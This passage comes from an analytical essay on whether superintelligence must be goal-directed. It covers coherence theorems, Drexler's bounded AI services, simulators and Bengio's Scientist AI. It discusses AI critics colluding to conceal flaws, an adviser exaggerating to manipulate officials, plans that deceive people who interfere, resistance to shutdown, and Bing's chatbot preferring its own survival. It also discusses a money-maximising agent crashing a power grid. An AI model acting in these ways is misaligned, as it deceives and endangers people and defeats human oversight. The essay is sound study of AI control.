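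Drexler gives less exotic examples than the twitching robot, which nobody would build. A system that never acts satisfies the axioms, and so does one that values all outcomes equally. So does a system that acts only once, since it has no second choice that could conflict with the first. A more useful example is a translation program, which people already build. If it always gives the same output for the same input, it can't make inconsistent trades, however much it knows about language and the world. Drexler also imagines a car that takes a passenger to a chosen address and steers using superhuman predictions of what people would approve of. Each of these systems could contain any amount of knowledge and reasoning without having any goal beyond its present task.

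### Good and bad descriptions

Ronny Fernandez replied to Shah that a description can be accurate and still be a bad one. A program to predict the twitching robot could just print "twitch" again and again. It could instead model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and select the movement that scores highest on a utility function made to fit the robot, but it would then be much longer and no more accurate. Describing a chess computer by its goal is more useful, because we can predict much of its play by asking which moves would help it win, and this is far easier than working through its code by hand.

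Fernandez therefore suggested that a system is goal-directed if treating it as an expected utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. The utility functions of systems that pass this test will generally be simple ones, such as winning at chess. He expects these systems to seek computing power and protect themselves, because we would predict them by imagining what we would do if we had their goals.

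This deals with the robot example, but it doesn't restore the argument. Shah answered that the test's result may reflect the observer more than the system. Some of his relatives find it easiest to predict their laptops by assuming that the laptops want things, but that doesn't mean the laptops will try to take over the world. Even with a better test, we would need a reason to think that a superintelligence would pass it. Fernandez expected that it would, but deferred his explanation.

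The trick also fails if we fix in advance what the system can care about. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers a world in which each state and action fully determine the next state, and values that depend only on the state at some final time. Behaviour can then conflict with every strict ranking of outcomes. Suppose a robot can finish in either the hall or the study, whether it starts in the kitchen or the bedroom. It goes to the hall from the kitchen, but to the study from the bedroom. No utility function over final positions explains both choices unless the robot is indifferent between the hall and the study.

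We can find the inconsistency only if we know what the robot would do from more than one starting point, and that it cares about where it finishes rather than the route it takes. These assumptions make coherence a meaningful requirement, but assuming that the system cares about final results already assumes most of what the original argument was supposed to prove.

### Coherence as a pressure

Grace accepts that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour, but she thinks logic is the wrong standard, because coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also points out that a system may look coherent from the outside while its internal preferences conflict.

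She illustrates this with two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. An observer sees two stationary cars, but we would expect the second to drive off eventually, once the couple settle their argument.

In her software example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 a week, which adds morning classes, and later a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings, which rules those classes out. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. We could invent a utility function that makes this sequence of purchases ideal. But if the assistant's actual goals are for its user to have both a good membership and more money, and it has weighed the two inconsistently, it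 is wasting $52 a year by its own standards.

Grace describes three ways such waste could lead to change. The system might notice the waste and revise its own preferences. Its developers might revise them, or select a different system that wastes less. Or more coherent competitors might do better.

Grace expects the revised system to have much the same preferences as before, with less conflict between them. A system that values a red ball at anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is likely to settle on a figure like twelve, and is very unlikely to develop a strong preference for one exact sequence of trades. A system that stops working against itself will also pursue its aims more forcefully. By contrast, a company that gets a new chief executive with different priorities every few months wastes a lot of effort starting and cancelling projects. Grace therefore expects pressure towards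 coherence to be pressure towards goal-directedness as well.

She does not claim to know how strong this pressure is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and still choose inconsistently in the Allais paradox. AI Impacts lists what has to be true before a system will reform itself. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if its preferences are spread across a complicated mechanism. Loss must be likely enough to make the problem a priority. The system must then respond by becoming coherent, rather than by deciding that losing money is fine, and it must be able to change its own preferences.

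Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that nobody knows what it means for a real system to be internally coherent, a more basic problem that he said Grace had skipped. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but ends up defining them as whatever tends to produce certain behaviour across many circumstances. Ngo thinks this brings back Shah's problem, because any behaviour will fit some set of preferences.

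Ngo compares utility to the health points in a video game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about why more points are better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers. One commenter replied that a points system could still help doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed but thinks designing an AI is more like designing the liver.

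Ngo is right that we can't yet inspect a neural network and list its preferences. But we can often recognise waste before we have a theory of it, as with the couple in the car. His criticism weakens precise predictions, such as a claim that a system will maximise a particular function, more than it weakens Grace's expectation of a general trend.

Shah and Grace disagree less than it seemed. Shah accepts that a system with weak or conflicting goals may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently, but he rejects the earlier inference that an intelligent system must have goals at all. Grace agrees that the pressure probably doesn't affect systems that have nothing like preferences.

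### Refusing to compare

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the first step of Yudkowsky's argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He examined the theorems that people cite and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that a gambler with inconsistent probabilities can be led into a sure loss, but they restrict only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

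Thornley thinks completeness is the axiom we have least reason to accept. It isn't trivial, even though an agent that has to choose will choose something, because an agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. Most of us would be indifferent between two jars that each contain ten dollars, and an extra dollar in one jar would make us prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might also have no preference, and still have none after we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap has incomplete preferences, so no utility function can represent them.

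An agent with gaps in its preferences seems vulnerable to one kind of money pump. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A) to the egg alone (A-minus), but it has no preference between the album (B) and either of them.

The agent starts with A. Somebody offers to swap A for B, and the agent may accept because it doesn't prefer A. Somebody then offers to swap B for A-minus, and the agent may accept again because it doesn't prefer B. It now has the egg without the dollar, when it could have kept both.

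The agent can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A for B, it refuses to trade B for A-minus, because A-minus is worse than A. It keeps B and has lost nothing by its own standards. The rule doesn't make it act against its preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

Thornley proves that this works generally, provided the agent knows which trades are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule tells it to take C. That would go against its preferences only if B were better than C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

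Requiring the agent to know what is coming is a serious limitation. Suppose the agent swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, and the album then burns in an unexpected fire. Someone offers it the egg alone. Read literally, the rule forbids the agent to accept, because the egg alone is worse than the egg with the dollar. But the rule also forbids it to end up with nothing, which is worse still. An agent in an uncertain world would need a more careful rule. It would also have to remember what it had turned down, and an observer who saw only its latest choice might wrongly conclude that it preferred the album to the egg.

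Still, Thornley's example shows that an agent can avoid sure losses without complete preferences. This may also weaken the case for the other axioms, because the most careful money-pump arguments for them, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness. Some researchers now hope to use preferential gaps to design agents that don't resist shutdown.

Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem that if an agent puts a price on every possible swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. By the end they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had just left an assumption unstated.

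### Is it worth the trouble?

Adam Bales, also a philosopher, has questioned the second step of the argument, that a capable system will make sure nobody can exploit it. He also notes that there is no true money pump against an agent that violates continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to remove a 1% risk or a one-in-a-trillion risk. This is odd, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent gets a little safety for its penny each time.

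Bales observes that some successful organisations are exploitable in principle. Suppose three company directors vote on plans X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director is consistent, but a majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. The board's preferences therefore form a cycle, like the fruit trader's. Boards still decide by majority vote, even in very competitive markets.

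One explanation is that money pumps are rare outside philosophy. To run one, somebody has to know the victim's preferences, want to exploit them, and own the right goods to trade. A person who wants to take advantage of an AI could more easily lie to it, threaten it, or use better knowledge of the stock market against it, and perfect coherence would not protect the AI from any of these.

Coherence also has drawbacks. Developers could use the same effort to improve the system in other ways, and applying the expected-utility rule exactly to a detailed model of the world would take an impossible amount of computation. An AI with circular preferences might also not want to build a coherent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a coherent successor would have to drop one of those preferences. If the successor dropped the preference for C over A, it might spend money to replace C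 with A, even though its creator prefers C.

Bales concludes that AI systems will probably come under some pressure to approximate expected utility maximisation, mostly in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a real danger. He adds that we couldn't predict the behaviour of even a known expected utility maximiser without knowing something about its utility function, and that this knowledge might then account for most of our ability to predict what it does.

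His doubts about exploitation don't fully answer Grace, because a system can waste resources without being exploited. If the cancer programme orders a chemical on Monday, cancels it on Tuesday and orders it again on Wednesday, it loses two days even though nobody tricked it. But the example of the company board shows that a good deal of inconsistency can survive even strong competition.

### The premise that training has to supply

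Some defenders of Yudkowsky's argument say that Shah's objection misses the point, because the argument was always partly about how systems come to exist. When developers train an AI by grading its results, a strategy that goes round in circles gets worse grades than one that doesn't. Training therefore tends to remove such strategies, and it should also remove any strange preference for histories full of circular trades. Similar selection would explain why animals mostly behave as if they had stable rankings of food, safety and rest, although an animal that preferred running in circles to eating is mathematically possible.

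This argument is better than the one from the theorem alone, and Shah's supporters have few objections to it. It gives a reason to think that a system will care about outcomes, which they said was missing. But that reason depends on facts about training, so it is only as reliable as our knowledge of what training does.

The argument therefore applies only if a system already has preferences about results in the world, across many different situations. Inconsistency will then make it lose some of what it prefers. The system, its developers or its competitors will have a reason to reduce that loss, and as they do, the system will behave more like an optimising agent. The change should go furthest where the losses are frequent and large. Even there, the system might keep some preferential gaps, or still have preferences about how it gets its results.

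The empirical premise is that the methods people use to build highly capable systems also give those systems lasting preferences about outcomes. Developers do now reward models for results, such as code that passes its tests, which discourages a model from wasting steps while it writes the code. But they grade the model when the task ends, so it could become extremely efficient within each task and still have no preference about what happens afterwards, including whether anyone runs it again. For such a model to become an agent that resists shutdown, training would have to give it preferences that extend beyond the graded tasks.

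## Could superintelligence be a set of bounded services?

A system that works efficiently within each task but has no preference about what happens afterwards would not fit the optimising-agent model. In 2019, Drexler concluded that people using only such systems could do everything a superintelligent agent could do, including improving AI.

### Learning in one place, working in another

In a summary of Drexler's report, Shah uses "service" for any AI system that performs a bounded task. A bounded task can require enormous knowledge. A superhuman translator would need to know a lot of chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook well, but its job would end when the translation was finished.

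Such a system can stay exactly as its developers tested it, because software doesn't have to learn while it works. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars. Each car records what happens on the road but doesn't change its own software. The developer trains a new version on the whole fleet's records, tests it, and sends it to every car. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one.

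A fixed set of services would still fail at any task that nobody had built a service for. Drexler's solution is to treat building a new service as one more task for services to perform. Suppose a hospital wants a system that reads a new kind of scan. One service collects the doctors' requirements. Others propose a design, assemble training data, and train and test the result, and another monitors the finished system and suggests upgrades. None of them has to be able to read scans. The collection can eventually take on any task, although no single service can, which is why Drexler calls the model "comprehensive" AI services.

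AI research is also made up of tasks, so if AI can gradually take over any human task, it can gradually take over AI research. One system might find a better training method while another designs a faster chip, and developers would use the method and the chip to build successors to both systems. This would produce Good's intelligence explosion without any system improving itself. Drexler thinks this is the shorter route, because a self-improving agent would need all the same research abilities and would also have to combine them in one autonomous system.

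The shorter route could be very fast. People can set the aims of basic research and monitor its products without taking part in each step, so he thinks human oversight need not slow it down. He expected familiar dangers, such as crime, military instability and economic disruption, to arrive sooner than most people thought.

Drexler has since summed up the view in the slogan that intelligence is a resource and not an entity. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, he points to models that design proteins, models that solve geometry problems, and language models that answer questions, all of which people can copy and run millions of times. He sees a lot of intelligence in these systems, but no single entity that has it.

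The slogan describes those systems fairly, but people could still turn the resource into an entity, and Drexler accepts that powerful agents are possible. The case for safety therefore has to rest on how people organise the resource.

### A tunnel under a strait

*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's retrospective on two years of essays, bases its plan for organising AI systems on human institutions. People have sent spacecraft to the Moon although nobody understood the whole project and no single agent controlled it. Drexler thinks superintelligent systems could fill the roles in such an organisation without changing its structure.

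Suppose a government wants a railway tunnel under a strait. One system discusses the project with officials and turns their wishes into a specification, with limits on cost, noise and construction time. A second system then predicts what people will approve of or object to, and flags that nobody has mentioned the fishing grounds.

Several systems then propose competing designs. One design would bore through the rock, another would sink prefabricated tubes into a trench, and a third would use a bridge. Each system drafts its design, simulates it, scores it against the specification and tries again. Meanwhile, systems built to find faults examine the proposals, and one finds that the joints between the tubes would leak in a moderate earthquake.

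The government makes the choice after seeing the costs, benefits and risks of each option. A superintelligent adviser might manipulate that choice, and Drexler suggests that developers prevent this through how they score its advice. Suppose the bored tunnel would be worth 10 to the country. An honest description has a 50% chance of persuading the minister, and an exaggerated one has a 90% chance. If developers score the adviser on the expected result of giving the advice, it earns 0.5 × 10 = 5 for honesty and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for exaggeration. If they score it on how good the result would be *if* the minister accepted, it earns 10 either way, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Drexler warns that competition could undermine this safeguard, because customers may prefer whichever adviser has the most appealing message.

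Construction is split into jobs, each with its own budget and deadline. One system schedules the next 200 metres of drilling, and another orders a month's concrete. Monitoring systems compare progress with the plan. When the rock turns out to be softer than the survey suggested, the planning systems revise the design and officials approve the change. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says that the problem of getting an AI to accept correction does not arise in this kind of arrangement, because the plans include steps for revising them.

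He expects people to hand over decisions that depend on split-second timing, such as those in missile defence or financial trading, but to keep the strategic ones. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and people have time to choose between options for something like a tunnel design.

### Do bounded tasks stay bounded?

Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that instrumental convergence is not general. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, a superintelligent system can have a very small goal, such as producing a drilling schedule by Friday for less than $5,000 of computing time. Bostrom's reasons for avoiding shutdown and gathering resources apply to goals that concern the future. Still running on Saturday would not help the scheduler meet its goal, and buying more computers would put it over budget.

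Drexler also expects training to remove any remaining goals beyond the task. If developers penalise a system for the computing power it uses, any planning that doesn't help with the task lowers its score. Engineers who design a car purely to win races likewise don't leave room for forty passengers. He contrasts this with evolution, in which every animal's ancestors had to survive before they could do anything else. Developers select models for how well they perform tasks, and this doesn't build in an urge to survive from the start.

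Drexler wrote in his retrospective that for a bounded task, optimisation means minimising resource use. One online critic called this flatly false, because a salesman's problem is to sell as much as possible. Drexler's argument works if developers count resource use in the score and specify how much of the result is enough, as in "Schedule this drilling for under $5,000". The critic is right about tasks such as "increase sales", which do not meet those conditions.

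Long projects are harder to bound. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo points to the "overseer", the service that would combine and direct all the others. It would need broad knowledge of the world and superhuman planning, and it would have to keep running for as long as its plans took to carry out. If a tunnel takes twelve years to build, a system whose goal is to complete it has a reason to avoid shutdown until the work is done, so the goal's end date offers little protection in the early years.

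Several systems could also share the overseer's job, each planning a different month's work and none scored on whether the tunnel opened. Ngo guessed that Drexler would give this answer, and said their real disagreement would then be about whether a divided overseer could compete with a single one.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, raised a different problem in reply to Shah's summary. Suppose somebody asks a planning service for a way to cure cancer, and the service runs for its allotted time, prints a plan and stops. Dai asked why bounding the service would prevent the plan from including human extinction, or the deception of anyone who might interfere. Shah agreed that the dangerous subgoals had moved "one level up", from the planner to the plan. He thought they would be easier to spot and fix there, but admitted he couldn't say exactly why.

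A ten-minute limit on the planner does not limit a twelve-year plan it produces. Drexler's arrangement addresses this by having critics examine the plan and people choose whether to use it. But Dai was imagining somebody who had removed those stages to save time, and the limit on the planner offers no protection against that person.

### Could the critics conspire?

Having many superintelligent critics check a superintelligent designer would be useless if they all covered for one another. Drexler thinks people can make such collusion very unlikely. Collusion is easiest among a few similar parties that deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and need only some of the group to join in. Engineers have practical reasons to create the opposite conditions. They want many critics with different training, because different critics find different faults. They can give each critic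 only the information it needs, and start it afresh for every job so that it can't return a favour. A fault is then exposed if even one critic reports it.

The amount of protection depends on how independent the critics are. Suppose ten critics review the tunnel design, and each has an 80% chance of concealing a dangerous flaw. If they behave independently, the chance that all ten conceal it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If they are ten copies of one model with the same instructions, they may all do the same thing, and the chance could stay close to 80%.

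Some writers have imagined systems intelligent enough to infer one another's existence and cooperate without communicating. Drexler replies that such systems would also infer that some of the others were judges and competitors with different knowledge, and that a joint deception was likely to fail. This reply assumes that the systems really do differ.

By 2023, he was pointing out that developers can make language models diverse through training and instructions, and that memory and communication between models are optional. But it is often cheaper to use one model in every role and let the copies share a record of their work, which recreates several of the conditions he wanted to avoid. Copies may also overlook the same flaw without colluding, which would leave passengers in the tunnel in about as much danger as if they had colluded.

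### Does dividing the work make it worse?

Ngo summed up his objections as a dilemma. Individual services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

He gave the writing of his comments as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide the work between one service that understood ideas and another that wrote essays. People also use most of the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need the same abilities, one system that learns new tasks quickly may be more efficient than continually training separate ones.

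Shah made a similar argument from the history of machine learning. In "end-to-end" training, developers train one network to turn the input into the final output, without designing the steps in between. That approach had overtaken hand-structured systems in computer vision and language. Shah expected services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computing power. But Shah also expected unified agents to do better at most tasks once people could build them.

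Drexler does not object to using end-to-end training to make individual components. But he doubts that merging everything is useful, since a chemical company would gain little by combining its organic chemistry with its customer relations. He also mentions a Google translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks, which developed their own specialities during training.

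This example supports Ngo's view at least as much as Drexler's. Ngo accepts that advanced AI may be modular, but he thinks systems will be uncompetitive if people have to specify what each module does, or even understand it. Nobody assigned the translation experts their specialities, and Drexler calls those specialities peculiar. Ngo says that if any part that does useful computation counts as a service, so does each lobe of a human brain, and a set of such services could be as dangerous as any agent. The safety benefits of Drexler's model come from divisions that people can inspect, and training doesn't necessarily produce such divisions.

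### An agent with no agents in it

Suppose the government does get a set of services it can inspect, and none of them has the goal of opening the tunnel. A court then stops the work to protect the fishing grounds. The monitoring service reports a delay. The planning service has a standing instruction to suggest remedies for delays, so it proposes a legal appeal and an alternative route, and the budgeting service finds the money for both. Each service completes a small task and stops. An observer could still predict these events very well by assuming that the project as a whole had the goal of opening the tunnel.

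Drexler calls tendencies like this "tropisms", after the way plants grow towards light. He expects them across whole economies, where people maintain useful software, competitors improve their technology, and successful services earn resources. These tendencies match most of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, but Drexler thinks it would be a mistake to say the economy has a will of its own. He also objects to treating many services as one agent, because a client can get a second opinion from a rival service.

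He leaves open the possibility that the whole could behave like an agent. He wrote that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and asked for more research on when linked services would start to act like an agent. In the tunnel project, the practical difference is that officials can cancel the next round of tasks and no component has a reason to stop them.

That safeguard depends on the officials keeping their role. Ngo expects companies to remove people to become more efficient. When a chief executive can no longer improve on the AI's advice, the company has little reason to keep one. Somebody may then give the combined system a goal like "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

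Somebody might also build a dangerous agent on purpose. Drexler imagines a system with internet access that is told to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid to bring the price down. An online critic later remarked that an individual who wants more money has a need for an open-ended money-making agent, even if the productive economy doesn't.

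Drexler's list of remaining risks also includes services that help criminals, services that threaten jobs or privacy while doing exactly what their users want, and harmful services that people enjoy. In *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander thought services could be safer and easier to control than agents, but he still worried about malicious users and whether the systems would work towards broadly good outcomes.

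Drexler hopes that superintelligent security services will be in place before anyone builds a superintelligent agent. Dai asked why there would be any gap between the two, since as soon as the services existed, someone could combine them into an agent or use them to design one. Shah thought Drexler would reply that such an agent would be little more capable than the services around it, and so couldn't take over. Dai answered that if this were true, the world would need only ordinary policing, whereas Drexler describes a special defensive effort that takes time to prepare. So the defence depends heavily on the security services being ready before the agent is built.

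### How the forecasts have done

Some of Drexler's 2019 forecasts have held up very well as of late 2026. He expected AI to speed up AI development through many separate research tasks, and it is doing so without needing an agent that rewrites itself. He predicted that AI could learn what people approve and disapprove of from large bodies of text, as language models now do. He also predicted that neural networks would use conventional software through interfaces much like those people use, and models now routinely search the web and run code this way.

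Drexler was wrong about specialisation. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, and that generality was "a challenge, not a default". He found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. A single language model can now translate, write software, answer medical questions and plan journeys. In 2023, he acknowledged that language models had significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be much more complicated to build than a set of services, though he did not think they had refuted it.

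Drexler's claim that general agents would offer "no compelling value" is harder to judge. Long-running general agents are now common, and people find them valuable. Drexler can reply that most of them receive a task, work within a budget and stop, which makes them services. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he says that "agentic" workflows organise task-focused behaviour and do not pursue goals autonomously. That reasonably describes an agent that converts a codebase from one programming language to another. But Ngo objected in 2019 that "service" was a fuzzy notion that might not make sense for much more powerful AI. If a general system that works alone for days still counts as a service, it is difficult to say what would have proved the forecast wrong.

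In the same retrospective, Drexler says that systems with many components have become dominant, and quotes Berkeley researchers who wrote in February 2024 that such systems were increasingly producing the best results. One of his critics had seen the opposite trend in 2023, towards one huge system that acts as a unit. Both trends are visible in late 2026, because developers often build a system with many roles and then give most of them to the same general model. Drexler wrote the retrospective in roughly this way, giving a bounded task to Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude. Claude identified and summarised the main ideas in his essays, and Drexler made the decisions, directed the revisions and edited the result.

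We can't judge his forecast that leaders will keep control of strategy until AI advice is consistently better than their own judgement and their rivals have stopped checking such advice. The order of events already looks less favourable than he hoped, since useful general agents have appeared long before a comprehensive set of superintelligent services. These agents are not the self-transforming kind he had in mind, so the defences he proposed might still come in time, but Dai's doubt about the interval now seems well founded.

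Drexler has adjusted his proposal mainly by arguing that general abilities can support focused roles. Developers can take a broad model and narrow it with further training, instructions and limits on what it can reach. This keeps the organisation he proposed but changes what makes it safe. The translator he described in 2019 could not have planned an attack on a power grid, because it would have been unable to plan. A language model doing the same translation may be able to plan, so safety depends on its training, instructions and permissions. He noted in 2023 that such a model can play an assistant with a bounded goal or propose a plan for world conquest, depending on its prompt.

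## Could it be a predictor with no goals of its own?

A language model can write as a modest assistant or as someone who wants to conquer the world, and it may have neither character's goals itself. On this view, a superintelligence could be an extraordinarily good predictor, and any goals in its output would belong to the people or characters whose words it predicts.

### What the loss rewards

While a language model is learning to predict text, developers measure its errors with a number called the loss:

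L = −Σ log P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

w₁ … wₙ are the tokens (words or parts of words) so far, wₙ₊₁ is the token that actually came next, and P is the probability the model gave it. Σ sums over every position in the training text. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident wrong prediction adds a lot.

Suppose that in the training text, "the defendant pleaded" continues with "guilty" 70% of the time and with "not" 30% of the time. A model that gives the two words these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). If it gives "guilty" 90% and "not" 10%, its average loss is 0.76. No other pair of probabilities gives a lower loss than 70% and 30%, so training pushes the model towards the true frequencies.

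The training loss doesn't measure what a prediction does to the world. The text already exists when training starts, so no guess can change the next word, and nobody acts on the model's guesses. An agent that cared about predicting well would have reason to make people write more predictable text, acquire more computers and stop anyone from switching it off. This kind of training can't reward those actions, because the model never gets a chance to take them. The network might still develop an optimiser inside it as a by-product, but the loss doesn't directly favour goals about the world.

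The loss rewards predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If people usually get a question wrong, the best prediction of their answer is a wrong answer. Alexander's *Janus' Simulators* retells the story of a user who asked a model a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer and got a smart one. The first time, the model was only continuing a text that contained the question. A raw predictor is therefore not an oracle in Bostrom's sense, although a well-chosen prompt can make it work like one.

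### One network, two characters

A program generates a page of text from a predictor by repeatedly picking a token according to the predictor's probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the predictor on the longer text.

Suppose a council wants to fell an old oak to widen a road. We give a model the opening of a letter by a woman who has lived beside the tree for sixty years, and it continues with her plan to delay the contractors until the nesting season, when they would have to stop. We then give it the opening of a memo by the road engineer, and it continues with a plan to finish before the birds arrive. Each character has a goal, makes plans and anticipates the other side, but the same network, with the same weights, produced both. If we asked for a play with both characters, the network would write both parts, and either one might lose.

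The simulator account, which the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed in 2022, uses this difference to separate the network, or simulator, from its characters, or "simulacra". The laws of physics govern a fox and a rabbit without sharing either animal's goals, and the network simulates the woman and the engineer in much the same way. It can also simulate things that have no goals, such as a weather report. Being better at prediction doesn't limit it to cleverer or more determined characters, because predicting a foolish character well requires producing foolish plans.

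Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the same behaviour as role play. A chatbot's hidden instructions describe a helpful assistant, and the model continues the script as such an assistant would. They compare the model to an improvising performer because it keeps many possible characters open rather than settling on one fully worked-out character in advance. Each new line of the conversation rules some out.

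They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, because it had not settled on a particular object during the game.

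Shanahan and colleagues note that a model with a hidden monologue could write down an object at the start of a game of twenty questions and stick to it. Many current models write private notes before they answer, so a character's plan can now last much longer than the game suggests. But those notes are still text that the model continues, and different notes could lead to a different plan.

Role play also offers a way to tell different kinds of falsehood apart. A chatbot that is making things up will give very different answers when it regenerates a reply. If it plays an honest character but has learned something false, its answers will hardly vary. A chatbot that plays a liar may also be consistent within one conversation, so Shanahan and colleagues suggest varying the listener. For example, a dishonest car dealer might have one customer who knows only a car's mileage and another who knows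 only its age. The dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so a tester who plays both customers can catch the contradiction.

In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Shanahan and colleagues interpret this as the sort of thing a threatened character says in human writing. They point out that it's unclear whether such a character would try to save the computers it runs on, all the conversations then in progress, or only the current one. An optimising agent would choose whichever of these served its goal, but a role-played character's choice depends on what the text so far implies about who it is.

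This is only mildly reassuring. A chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while it plays a part, and its training text contains many stories about AI that turns on humans to save itself. If the role-play account is right, the danger comes from the part being played, so changing the prompt can remove a dangerous goal without resistance from the underlying network, but it can also introduce one.

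### A scientist with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks imitating people is the wrong foundation, because a system that learns to imitate us may learn our drives too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain human behaviour instead of reproducing it. It combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

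The design depends on a distinction between "somebody wrote that X" and "X". Suppose a company announces that its new headache pill works. The announcement is a fact, and whether the pill works is an unknown that might help explain it. If 20% of such pills work, and companies make this announcement for 95% of the pills that work and 60% of those that don't, the chance that this pill works is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28%.

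If an independent trial then reports success, as it would for 80% of working pills and 5% of useless ones, the chance that the pill works rises to about 86%. A text predictor asked to continue the company's leaflet would write that the pill works, because companies write that in their leaflets. The Scientist AI should put the chance that it works at 28% before the trial and about 86% after it.

Neither building theories nor calculating probabilities from them seems to require a goal. A theory is good if it explains the data, regardless of who benefits from it. Once the theories, data and starting assumptions are fixed, each probability has only one correct value, which leaves no room to choose a more convenient one. The system can also predict what agents will do without being an agent, just as a criminologist can predict burglaries without wanting to commit them.

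*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea in more detail. A first stage labels almost all ordinary text as claims that somebody made. During training, whenever a text claims X, the system must also consider "X is true" as a possible explanation for the claim, so it learns to estimate what is true as well as what people say. A component called the Explainer can generate intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates the probability of each. Separate code, called the guardrail, then compares the predicted odds of a specified harm with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise those odds too much.

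Their central requirement is that training must never favour a predictor because of what its predictions bring about, and they give a formal test for this. If the starting assumptions treat two futures as equally likely, swapping those futures throughout the questions should swap the answers in the same way. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and a forecast of "up" makes "up" more likely. A predictor could steer the number to 5 by forecasting "up" whenever it was below 5 and "down" whenever it was above. The mirror image of this behaviour would steer the number to −5, so the predictor favours one of two equally likely futures and fails the test. The test would miss a predictor that steered the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

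Real training won't produce a perfect predictor, so Bengio and colleagues also ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous one. They prove a limit:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it raises the odds of the specified harm by more than an agreed amount. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with about the same loss. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the upper limit would be 1, which rules nothing out.

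They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20000.

Bengio and colleagues say that this figure only illustrates the scale, and that the proof doesn't assume independence. But the figure itself depends mostly on that assumption. A single mistaken belief, such as that flattery is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once, just as ten copies of one critic could all approve the same faulty tunnel. R depends on how common such shared causes are, and nobody can yet calculate R or C directly. The proof is sound, but the case for small numbers still rests on informal argument.

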